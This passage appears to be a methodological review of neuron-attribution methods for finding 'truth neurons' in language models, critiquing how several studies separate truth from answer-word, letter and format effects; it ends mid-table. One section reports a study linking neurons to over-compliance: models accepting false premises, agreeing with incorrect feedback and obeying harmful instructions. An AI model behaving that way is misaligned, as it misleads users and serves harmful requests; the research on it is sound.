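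Dropping the questions the model answers wrong makes the results worse. The answer-token neuron now ties with the truth neuron, because g equals m whenever the model is right, so the score becomes a neuron's average support for whichever answer the model gives. The Yes-bias neuron also gets a nonzero score again, 0.2, because 90 Yes questions and 60 No questions remain. That score grows with the size of the push, so a Yes-bias neuron that adds 5 to the margin on every question would also score 1.

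The filter can even give a positive score to noise. Suppose a neuron's attribution varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin varies with a standard deviation of 2 within each class, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time. The neuron scores zero on average over all questions but about 0.05 over those the model gets right, because the model is slightly more likely to be right when the noise favours the correct answer. With 1,500 right answers, 0.05 is about four standard errors above zero.

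Neurons that favour Yes may well exist. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) switched off groups of neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and recorded which tokens lost the most support. One group, which mattered only for an image-retrieval task, had mainly boosted decision words such as Yes, True and Match. This is limited evidence about individual neurons, because it concerns a group, comes from one example per task, and lists only the five tokens with the largest gains. If the group raised No by as much as Yes, its attribution to the margin would be zero.

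### Using activations in place of attributions

It is tempting to skip the attribution step and multiply each neuron's raw activation a by g. On balanced data this gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i a_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{a}_{\text{Yes}} - \bar{a}_{\text{No}}\right)$$

which is half the difference between the neuron's average activation on Yes questions and on No questions. This is the plain activation contrast, and it has the confound that the score is meant to address: it is positive for a truth neuron and for an answer-token neuron alike.

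The contrast can also give the wrong direction for a neuron's effect, as with the suppression neurons in GPT-2. For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 3 on Yes questions and 1 on No questions, and an output vector that lowers the margin by 0.1 per unit of activation. Its activation score is +1. Its attributions are −0.3 and −0.1, so its sign-aligned score is −0.1, which means that on balance it works against the correct answer.

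Attributions don't always separate truth from the answer word much better than activations do. For a late neuron that acts directly on the answer, the attribution with a zero baseline is roughly the activation times a fixed number, so the sign-aligned score is roughly the activation contrast times that number. The score shows whether the neuron helps and by how much, but it mixes truth and answer word in the same proportions as the activation contrast.

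The two scores differ when a neuron's effect depends on the question. Suppose that half the questions have reversed wording ("Is it incorrect that ...?"), with the correct answers balanced in each half, and that the model is right 75 per cent of the time in each. A truth neuron's activation matches g on the plain questions and −g on the reversed ones, so its activation score is zero. An answer-token neuron scores 0.5, so the contrast ranks it above the truth neuron. If later layers combine the truth neuron's signal with the wording so that it always supports the correct answer, its attribution equals g on every question and its sign-aligned score is 1.

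### Repairs

The first fix is to average within each class before combining the classes. Let S_Yes be the average of A over the Yes questions and S_No the average of −A over the No questions. The class-balanced score is (S_Yes + S_No)/2. A constant push of b adds b to S_Yes and subtracts b from S_No, so it cancels whatever the class sizes, including on a filtered dataset. The answer-token neuron still scores 1 on the 150 right answers.

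Reporting the smaller of S_Yes and S_No is stricter, because a neuron then scores well only if it helps on both kinds of question. On the full dataset, the answer-token neuron has S_Yes = 0.8 and S_No = 0.2. These scores equal 2H − 1 and 1 − 2F respectively, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, so the gap between them comes from the model's lean towards Yes.

The two scores are worth reporting even when they agree in sign, because Yes and No answers can differ in strength. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a model that writes text by refining it over several steps. After fine-tuning to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the model leaned heavily towards Yes and committed much more strongly to its Yes answers than to its No answers. The study attributes answers to input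 tokens, not neurons, but a neuron that passed on this difference would have larger attributions on Yes answers and could rank at the top by pooled average.

Using the smaller score can reject neurons that carry information about truth. Because of the Swish function, a neuron may respond to true claims but not to false ones. With a baseline of zero, such a neuron has S_Yes = 1 and S_No = 0, so the strict rule rejects it. If the baseline is instead the neuron's average activation over a balanced set, and the neuron's effect on the margin is linear, its attributions become +0.5 and −0.5, and both scores are 0.5. The same baseline reduces the attribution of a constant Yes-bias neuron to zero. A study that reports the smaller score should therefore also report the baseline.

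Neither repair deals with answer-token neurons. Doing so requires questions that the model answers incorrectly. The simplest way to use them is to divide all the questions into four cells by correct answer and model's answer, average g × A within each cell, and weight the four averages equally. Under the approximation above, the constant push and the push towards the model's answer both cancel, leaving β₁.

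| Neuron | S_Yes, all 200 | S_No, all 200 | Smaller of the two | Class-balanced, 150 right | Four cells, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias neuron | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer-token neuron | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Active only when the correct answer is Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This weighting makes the score less precise. Only 10 questions fall in the smallest cell (correct answer Yes, model says No), and each counts nine times as much as a question in the largest. If the attributions are equally noisy in every cell, the 200 questions give about as much precision as 105 spread evenly over the cells. A neuron that tracks what the model believes would also score badly, because when the model is sincerely mistaken, its belief matches its answer rather than the facts.

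Some published methods include parts of these repairs. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) ask multiple-choice questions with the options shuffled. A constant push towards the label A then helps in one order and hurts in another, so its effects can cancel within a single question. A push towards the answer the model has settled on does not cancel in this way, because it follows that answer to its new label.

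They attribute a cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of the correct answer, rather than a logit difference. For a two-way choice, the gradient of that loss already includes the sign alignment, but it also weights each question by the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. A question the model gets right by a logit margin of 4 has a weight of about 0.02, against 0.98 for one it gets wrong by the same margin. The gradient therefore emphasizes the questions the model gets wrong, which the filter removes.

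Arora and colleagues replace the average with an AUROC. To find neurons that represent a property, such as the last digit of a sum, they measure how well a neuron's attribution separates examples with the property from those without it. If the property is "the correct answer is Yes", the Yes-bias neuron gets 0.5 with any class balance and the truth neuron gets 1. The answer-token neuron gets 0.75 on the 200 questions but 1 on the 150 right answers, so this measure, too, distinguishes it from the truth neuron only if the examples include the model's errors. AUROC also doesn't measure the size or direction of a neuron's push. A neuron that pushes towards Yes by 1.2 on every Yes question and by 1.0 on every No question gets 1, even though it hurts the model on every No question.

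### Signed attributions in an audio study

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute the Yes-No margin to windows of sound. They gave five audio-language models synthetic ten-second scenes with yes/no questions, such as whether one sound came before another. They divided each scene into 20 windows and silenced different combinations of them. A window's attribution is its Shapley value, which is the average change in the margin when that window is added, taken over different orders of adding the windows.

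The study keeps the questions the models got wrong, so its results cover all four cells. For the ordering questions, Morais and colleagues report the net attribution on the sounds the question asks about, pooled over the models. The values come from shares of the total attribution, so they are not in logits.

| Ordering questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer Yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
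| Correct answer No | −0.051 | +0.112 |

Positive values here mean a push towards Yes. In every cell, the relevant sounds pushed towards the answer that the models went on to give. With the cells weighted equally, the component that follows the model's answer is 0.089, the component that follows the correct answer is 0.020, and the constant push towards Yes is 0.050. An analysis of only the correctly answered cases would have shown the expected signs, positive for Yes and negative for No, and suggested that the models were using the evidence correctly.

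Shapley values and neuron contributions both follow the answer to some extent automatically. Shapley values add up to the difference between the margin with the full audio and the margin with silence, so they lean positive whenever the sound moves the model to Yes. Neuron contributions lean the same way because together they make up much of the margin. Many neurons are therefore likely to show a small positive β₂ whatever they encode.

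The paper describes its sign convention in two ways. In the main text, the values refer to the margin when the model says Yes and to its negative when the model says No, so a positive value always supports the chosen answer. In the appendix, they refer to the margin itself, whatever the model says. Only the second description fits the pattern predicted in the appendix, where values are positive when the correct answer is Yes and negative when it is No. Under the first, the figures in the table would instead mean a constant push towards Yes of 0.089, a push towards the model's answer of 0.050 and almost no push (0.007) towards the correct answer.

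Questions about whether a sound occurs have a different limit. Only questions where the sound is present can be scored, because an absent sound has no window, and their correct answer is always Yes. On these questions, the net attribution was +0.420 when the model answered correctly and +0.098 when it answered incorrectly. Half the difference, 0.161, follows the model's answer. The remaining 0.259 of the +0.420 could be sensitivity to the sound or a constant push towards Yes, and no reweighting can separate the two without questions whose correct answer is No.

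*TRACE* also includes a model, Audio Flamingo Next, that did well below chance, answering only 31.2 per cent of the ordering questions correctly. If a neuron in that model pushed by 1 towards the model's own answer, its plain score would be −0.38, and a search based on that score could misclassify it as a neuron that promotes falsehood.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to remove the effect of the answer word from a model's activations before looking for truth. CCS uses two texts for each question, one ending in Yes (x⁺) and one ending in No (x⁻). For "Are cats mammals?", the Yes text is true and the No text is false. The two texts differ in their last word and in their truth, and only the difference in truth is of interest.

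CCS first averages the activation vectors of all the texts that end in Yes and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the texts that end in No. If the correct answer is Yes for half the questions, half the texts in each group are true. True and false texts then count equally in each average, so subtracting it removes the effect of the word but keeps the effect of truth. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets this way.

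A linear probe then assigns each text a probability p of being true. Training uses no labels and minimises, for each question,

$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises two probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could avoid this penalty by always giving 0.5, but the second term penalises that.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, while comparing the model's own probabilities for the two answers gave 62.8 per cent. Moving the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often raised the accuracy of that comparison to 67.2 per cent. Correcting the models' lean towards one answer therefore closed about half of the gap with CCS. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

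CCS has the advantage of pairing every question with both Yes and No, so the word carries no information about truth. Sign-aligned scoring uses one answer per question, and that answer is usually correct. But CCS supplies the answers in the text, so it tests how a model represents a given answer, not which answer the model would produce.

Without labels, though, CCS cannot distinguish truth from any other property that divides the questions in two. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output h for the Yes text and 1 − h for the No text. The two outputs add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

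The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in place of Yes and No, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes learned to tell Banana from Shed perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt stated what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

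On the ordinary prompts, the same methods did identify the sentiment of the reviews, so they can work when the property we want is the most prominent one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly says that subtracting the two averages removes the most salient difference between the texts, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues add that the subtraction only partly removes the difference between the two endings.

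Random words such as "Banana" and "Shed" don't confound sign-aligned scoring, because it uses the correct answers and those words are unrelated to them. Anything that correlates with the correct answer can still confound it, especially the model's own answer.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend CCS with a check on negation. They pair each statement with an opposing one and add Yes or No to both, which gives four texts. A probe that tracks the content should rate "statement, Yes" like "opposite, No". One that tracks the last word should rate "statement, Yes" like "opposite, Yes". Their contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

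$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

where a bar marks the opposing statement. In their example of a probe that separates the statements well, the index is 0.17. A probe that outputs 0.9 after every Yes and 0.1 after every No would get 0.82.

Their other measure, polar consistency, squares the differences between texts that should match and multiplies the result by two signs, so values near zero are good. It should be used with the contradiction index, because a probe that depends only on the last word also gets the ideal value of zero. For such a probe, the two quantities whose signs enter the formula are exactly zero.

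Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The two measures differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between negated statements and statements that expressed the opposition in other words, so the probes respond to the meaning of the negation to some degree. But only 52 per cent of the layers in these models separated the statements with more than 62.5 per cent accuracy. The statements were also harmful and safe claims about social groups, so a probe could succeed by tracking how objectionable a sentence is.

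## What did the studies that report truth neurons rule out?

To tell whether a neuron tracks truth or the answer word, researchers need questions that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues, who introduced the term "truth neuron", tested six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly, reasoning that a model that fails a question may lack the knowledge. Their models also chose between two answers labelled A and B rather than answering yes or no, so the answer that could be mistaken for truth in this study is a letter.

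### Attribution to the right letter minus the wrong one

Each prompt contained a question and two answers, one correct and one incorrect, in random order. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about myths, misconceptions and similar traps. In an older multiple-choice version, a decision tree that ignored the questions could in theory reach 79.6 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues used a newer two-option version, whose wrong answers match the right ones in length and format where possible, so a selected neuron is less likely to respond to the style of the answers.

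They computed two attributions for every unit on the same prompt, one to the probability of the correct letter and one to the probability of the wrong letter. Each unit's score was the difference between the two, averaged over questions. They scored units in attention blocks as well as MLPs, so some of their "truth neurons" may not be neurons in the sense used so far.

They used half of the questions to select units whose score reached a set fraction of the largest score on a question, for at least 40 per cent of those questions. On the other half, they used a t-test to check that each selected unit's average score was above zero. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter in proportion to the number of units tested.

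### What the shuffled letters cancel

This difference is a sign-aligned score that uses the letters A and B instead of Yes and No. Because the order is random, A and B are correct about equally often, so a constant push towards one letter roughly cancels out, as a constant push towards Yes does on balanced questions.

Keeping only the correctly answered questions can upset that balance if the model chooses one letter more often. Still, a fixed preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the selected neurons.

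The studies do less to rule out two other explanations. To answer, a model has to judge which text is correct, work out which letter goes with that text, and write the letter. A neuron that only relays the chosen letter is the answer-token neuron of this format, and it can score as well as a truth neuron once the model's wrong answers are filtered out. A neuron that links letters to texts can also score as well. Without it, a model might still recognise the true answer but lose track of whether it was A or B.

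The use of probabilities lets in a further kind of neuron. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of both letters by a small amount δ, which makes the model more likely to answer with a letter at all. The gap between the probabilities of the correct and wrong letters, P_c and P_w, then changes by about

$$\delta\,(P_c - P_w)(1 - P_c - P_w)$$

With P_c = 0.6 and P_w = 0.2, the change is 0.08δ. It is positive whenever the model favours the correct letter, as it does on every question in the filtered set. This neuron would have scored zero if the score were a difference of logits. The effect shrinks as the two letters take up more of the probability, so it matters most for models that sometimes answer in another format. A neuron that makes the model more confident in whichever answer it already favours would also score well.

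The t-test cannot rule out a letter relay, a binding neuron or a format neuron, because it checks only whether a unit's average score is reliably above zero, and all three would pass.

### What happened when the neurons were set to zero

Li and colleagues then set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA over ten shuffles of the answers. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random units. They also tested the selected units on a two-option version of TriviaQA, whose false answers came from GPT-4.1, and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question. The last two columns of the table give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

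| Model | Units zeroed | TruthfulQA before | Random units zeroed | Selected units zeroed | TriviaQA change | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67% | 65.91% | 58.59% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55% | 55.47% | 49.90% | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76% | 51.42% | 49.38% | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15% | 62.10% | 43.31% | −7.7 | −7.4 |
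| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06% | 58.46% | 50.04% | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89% | 61.85% | 49.35% | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Zeroing random neurons barely changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the number of neurons zeroed does not explain the drops. But the comparison favoured the selected neurons. Li and colleagues report in their appendix that they started with a selection threshold of 20 per cent and adjusted it for each model until performance changed noticeably while the model still followed instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. They were therefore chosen partly because they produced a drop in accuracy, and splitting the data for the t-test does not correct for that. Setting activations to zero can also damage a model in ways unrelated to what the neurons encode.

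OLMo-2-7B is an awkward case for the claim because it yielded more truth neurons than any other model, yet scored 50.76 per cent before any intervention, which is about chance. It may not have been guessing, since TruthfulQA contains popular misconceptions and a model could answer half of the questions correctly and consistently choose misconceptions on the rest. If it was guessing, though, the filter kept the guesses that happened to be correct, and the method would still have found neurons that supported the chosen letter. Zeroing 655 units lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, or about 11 questions out of 790.

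Llama-3.1-8B shows the largest effect, with accuracy falling to 43.31 per cent, which is below chance. A model that could no longer match the letters to the answers, or that always answered A, would average 50 per cent. Zeroing the units may have made the model favour the misconceptions, as one might expect if the units carried knowledge that normally overrides those misconceptions. Alternatively, the model may sometimes have written something other than A or B, and these replies may have been counted as wrong. Invalid replies on 30 per cent of questions would account for the whole drop if the remaining answers were as accurate as before, and 13 per cent would be enough if the remaining answers were guesses.

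The appendix gives no rule for scoring invalid replies on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, Li and colleagues say they compared the probabilities of the two options, so invalid replies cannot affect the result. Llama-3.1-8B still lost 7.7 points on TriviaQA, which suggests that the 37 units do more than enforce the answer format. But neurons that relay or bind letters could explain that loss just as well as truth neurons could.

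Li and colleagues offer two further findings in support of a general truth mechanism. Across the six models, zeroing the units reduced the probability of the correct answer by 22.1 per cent on average. Because this measure leaves out the probability of the wrong letter, it would also fall if the models became less likely to write any letter. The effect was also fairly even across categories of question, though weaker for questions about confusing one person with another. Zeroing neurons that handle letters would have an even effect too, because every question used letters.

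The results on the other two benchmarks have the same limitation, since all three use lettered options. They also lack a random control. Zeroing 655 units in OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on MMLU to 28.13 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but hardly affected its accuracy on TriviaQA. In Mistral-Nemo, accuracy fell on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. If the selected units represented truth in general, we would expect more similar losses on the two benchmarks. The large loss on MMLU might mean that OLMo's units help the model handle four options, but the study did not test this.

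### The same method on tasks that are not about truth

A different group, also called Li and colleagues, reused the *Truth Neurons* objective in their work on good and bad neurons, as a baseline for their own method, NeuronLLM. They applied both methods to four tasks with options A to D: classifying named entities, splitting sentences into phrases, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and commonsense reasoning. The baseline is not an exact replication because they added their own way of combining scores across examples.

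In LLaMA 2-7B, silencing 100 neurons selected by the truth-neuron objective cut accuracy, relative to its starting level, by 48 per cent on named entities, 17 per cent on phrases, 64 per cent on sentiment and 10 per cent on commonsense questions. Sentiment accuracy fell from 56 per cent to about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. So silencing neurons selected by this objective can have large effects, and push accuracy below chance, on a task that has no popular misconceptions for the model to repeat.

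Choosing the right label could reasonably be said to involve truth, since "this review is positive" can be true or false, but this broadens the idea of a truth neuron considerably. A neuron that helps on all such tasks might be tracking which option is correct, which in a lettered question is much the same as tracking the correct letter. The objective was also unreliable. In LLaMA 2-13B, silencing the neurons it selected had the opposite of the intended effect on two of the four tasks.

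The location of the neurons doesn't show whether they track truth or the Yes or No answer either. The *Truth Neurons* study reports clusters in the middle layers, with smaller ones in later layers, and notes that this fits earlier work on truth directions. But NeuronLLM's neurons for the four other tasks are also mostly in the middle and top layers, so the pattern is not specific to truth.

NeuronLLM improves on the truth-neuron design in some respects. It scores neurons by the correct letter's probability among the four options only, so raising all four logits equally doesn't improve a neuron's score. A comparison with QRNCA, an older method that uses the correct letter's probability over the whole vocabulary, suggests that this matters. On 300 questions about named entities, silencing QRNCA's neurons lowered the probabilities of all four letters together in 272 cases, while silencing NeuronLLM's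 good neurons did so in 81. Some of NeuronLLM's good neurons therefore still affect whether the model writes a letter, even though this effect doesn't raise their scores.

It also presents each question with the answer options in three different orders. Three orders can't put the correct answer in all four positions, so a fixed preference for one letter cancels only approximately on any one question.

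Shuffling doesn't remove neurons that relay the model's choice, but another rule could remove some of them. For each example, NeuronLLM lists the 5,000 neurons that most support the correct option and the 5,000 that most oppose it. It discards any neuron that appears on the first list for one example and the second list for another. A neuron that strongly relays the model's choice should appear on both, because it supports the correct option when the model is right and opposes it when the model is wrong. The rule can catch such neurons only if the model gets some examples wrong, and NeuronLLM uses just five examples per task. The rule has a similar purpose to weighting right and wrong answers separately, though it may also discard useful neurons whose effects vary between examples.

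The bad neurons are those that oppose the correct option overall. Doubling good neurons or silencing bad ones improved accuracy in most settings. In LLaMA 2-7B, doubling 100 good neurons raised accuracy by an average of 14 per cent relative to the starting level. Some of this gain could come from offsetting a preference for particular letters. But pure relays, which only pass on the model's choice, are a poor explanation for it, because doubling them should make the model more confident without correcting its mistakes.

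The researchers also separated neurons found for more than one task from task-specific ones. Silencing or doubling 100 shared neurons affected all four tasks in the same direction. The researchers interpret these neurons as reflecting shared abilities. But every prompt asked for a letter, and many of the shared neurons sit in deeper layers, so they could also be neurons for answering lettered questions.

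The task-specific neurons, by contrast, improved one task and harmed another. One set raised sentiment accuracy by 11 per cent but lowered commonsense accuracy by 12 per cent, and a set chosen for commonsense raised accuracy on that task by 11 per cent but lowered sentiment accuracy by 18 per cent. Neurons that only handle answer letters should not help one task while harming another, so these sets must carry some information about the task itself. The *Truth Neurons* study did not separate task neurons from letter neurons. Removing the neurons that also matter for unrelated lettered tasks would show how much of its effect depends on the answer format.

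### Neurons that predict false answers

Letters and fixed answer words drop out when a model answers in its own words. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, took this route and looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible answers that are false. They sampled several responses to each TriviaQA question and labelled them as right or wrong. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution at the answer tokens as a share of the layer's whole output:

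$$\frac{\lVert a\,w_{\text{out}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here, a is the neuron's activation, w_out is its output vector, and y is the layer's output. They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights, which are more active when the answer is false.

In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the classifiers used between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand, or about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy on TriviaQA ranged from 70.1 to 83.6 per cent, compared with 56.1 to 68.4 per cent for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions.

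Results were less consistent on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1 per cent, below the 50.6 per cent for a control that used random neurons. For Mistral-7B, the random neurons reached 80.9 per cent, so the task can be easy enough that a high score is weak evidence about the chosen neurons.

The answers are names, places and so on, so a neuron that favours Yes or a particular letter has no obvious advantage. When a model answers freely, correctness also coincides with truth, since a right answer is a true claim. But missing knowledge can still be mistaken for falsehood, because a neuron that responds to an unfamiliar name, or to the model's uncertainty, would predict false answers without representing whether any claim is true. The measure also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a neuron pushes towards the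 false answer or away from it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They don't claim that the neurons encode falsehood as such. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and tested how often models accepted a false premise, followed misleading context, agreed with incorrect feedback, and obeyed harmful instructions. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, although some models showed dips.

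Something close to a Yes bias could also explain these results. In all four tests, going along with the prompt counts as the failure, so a neuron that promotes agreement in general would produce the same results as one that specifically weakens resistance to falsehood. Questions with true premises and correct feedback would help tell the two apart, because a neuron that promotes agreement in general should raise acceptance there too.

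### Are the selected neurons special?

The 2026 re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with stricter labels in Gemma 3 4B and a related medical model, MedGemma 4B. It labeled a question faithful if all ten sampled answers were right and hallucinated if all ten were wrong, and dropped the rest. Explicit refusals counted as wrong, so a question that the model always declined to answer would be labeled hallucinated. This may help a classifier that only detects refusals.

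In Gemma, the classifiers predicted better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical dataset BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. They used only four to nine of the model's 348,160 neurons.

Which particular neurons the method picked mattered much less. Of the 22 the researchers examined across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not picked. Refitting the classifier on resampled data gave sets of neurons with an average overlap between 0.45 and 0.69 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original picks remained among the top neurons. Keeping two neurons that carry the same information does not improve a sparse classifier, so which one it keeps can depend on chance variation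 in the data.

The sets also varied by subject. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The classifiers transferred better than the neurons did. The one trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ. The one trained on BioASQ reached an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was only 0.502. It could still rank the answers somewhat, but its threshold no longer separated the two classes.

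The re-examination's authors conclude that the neurons as a group have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for prediction:

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | H-neurons silenced | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

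Silencing the H-neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 points, but silencing random neurons also lowered it by 1.4 points. On BioASQ, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the effect attributed to the H-neurons. The reported significance tests compare silencing the H-neurons with no intervention, so they don't establish that the H-neurons differ from random ones.

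Silencing these neurons and doubling them both lowered accuracy. This is also surprising, because silencing them should have raised accuracy if they caused false answers. The result is what one would expect if any disturbance did slight harm. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether general ability suffered.

### Yes/no questions about bias

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, also use yes/no questions, but about social bias rather than factual truth. Their method, KnowBias, looks for neurons that encode knowledge of what counts as bias and amplifies them while the model is running. One of the three types of question asks whether, for example, race influences problem-solving skills, and the expected answer is No. The other two ask, in different words, whether believing so is a form of bias, and the expected answer is Yes.

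Two-thirds of the expected answers are Yes: 150 of the 225 questions in the full set, and 30 of the 45 in the smaller set that works about as well. Pan and colleagues calculate each neuron's attribution for the probability of the expected answer, without subtracting its attribution for the other answer. They select neurons whose attribution is large on at least a certain share of questions. If that share is two-thirds or less, a neuron that always pushes towards Yes can qualify on the Yes questions alone, even though it does harm on the No questions.

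Pan and colleagues also selected neurons with each type of question separately and report that mixing the types gave more stable results. They say this is because the types cover different aspects of bias knowledge. But each type has only one expected answer, so only the mixed set contains both Yes and No answers. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the variety of question types or the mix of answers helped.

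The effects of amplifying the neurons make a pure Yes bias less plausible, because the benchmarks measure which continuation or answer a model prefers, not whether it says Yes. On StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotyped and other continuations, amplifying neurons that Pan and colleagues had found with questions about race raised Llama-3.2-3B's score for gender from 0.70 to 0.86, where 1 is ideal. It also worked better than amplifying a random set of the same size. It is hard to see why a general push towards Yes would produce these results.

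It doesn't follow that the neurons detect bias. In three examples from Pan and colleagues, amplifying the neurons made the two relevant continuations almost equally likely. In one, the stereotyped continuation, about stealing a car, rose from 0.11 to 0.50, while a harmless one about taking food to a homeless shelter fell from 0.84 to 0.50. Benchmarks of this kind can give a good score to a model that rates both continuations as equally likely. On CrowS-Pairs, another test they use, the unbiased score is 0.5. The unrelated continuation became even less likely in all three examples, so the model hadn't lost the ability to distinguish options. But neurons that blur the difference between two social descriptions would produce the same figures as neurons that detect that one of them is biased.

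All the selection questions are also about bias, so a neuron that responds to the topic could be active on every question and contribute to the expected answer. Questions that mention race and bias but have the opposite answer would test for this. One example is "Is it racial bias to think that exercise improves sleep?"

### Reading the candidate answers themselves

TruthV (2025) measures the activity of MLP units as the model processes the text of each candidate answer, so the model doesn't have to respond with a letter or with Yes or No. A neuron therefore cannot score well by tracking which of those responses the model is about to give.

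The true and false texts also differ in ways other than truth. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually assign a higher probability to "Canberra" than to "Sydney" after the words "The capital of Australia is". A unit that responds to expected words would then be more active on the true text. So would a unit that responds to a word or name that happens to be more common in true answers. Differences in length and style can have similar effects.

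Comparing the units with the probability of the text would show whether they carry any information beyond that probability. The most useful pairs are those in which the false answer is more probable, as with a popular misconception, because a unit that tracks truth would then respond differently from one that tracks probability. Even passing this test would show only that a unit correlates with truth.

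The table compares the studies by the rival explanations that their designs exclude.

| Study | Fixed preference for a word or letter | Relay of the model's chosen answer | Push towards the required format | Main rival left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truth Neurons* | Mostly excluded by shuffling | Not excluded | Not excluded on TruthfulQA, excluded on TriviaQA | Binding letters to answers |
| *H-Neurons* | Excluded for prediction by free-text answers | No fixed answer word to relay | No letter or Yes/No format | Missing knowledge, or general agreement |
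| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Excluded by free-text answers | No fixed answer word to relay | No letter or Yes/No format | Refusals, or general damage from the intervention |
| NeuronLLM | Mostly excluded by shuffling | Partly excluded if the examples include errors | Excluded from the selection score | Skill at the task, since none of the four tasks tests truth as such |
| KnowBias | Not excluded by the selection, unlikely given the benchmarks | Not excluded by the selection | Not excluded by the selection | The topic of bias, or indifference between options |
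| TruthV | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | How probable the text is |

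## Which question designs separate truth from the answer word?

A neuron that tracks only the model's chosen answer could pass most of the tests in the truth-neuron studies, because the chosen answer and the true claim coincided. Researchers can separate the two by asking a different question about the same fact.

### Truth, question polarity and response mapping

The full design varies three things, each coded +1 or −1. Proposition truth, t, is +1 if the claim is true. Question polarity, q, is +1 for an affirmative question ("Is it correct that ...?") and −1 for a reversed one ("Is it incorrect that ...?"). Response mapping, k, is +1 if Yes and No have their usual meanings and −1 if the instructions swap them. (From here on, q and k no longer stand for accuracy and the criterion.) A model that obeys must say the word

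$$y = t \times q \times k$$

where +1 is Yes and −1 is No. This is the correct answer, g in the earlier formulas. For the capital of Australia, the design has eight cells:

| Claim | Question | Mapping | t | q | k | Word y | Truth neuron | Answer-token neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | correct? | usual | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes | high | high |
| Sydney | correct? | usual | −1 | +1 | +1 | No | low | low |
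| Canberra | incorrect? | usual | +1 | −1 | +1 | No | high | low |
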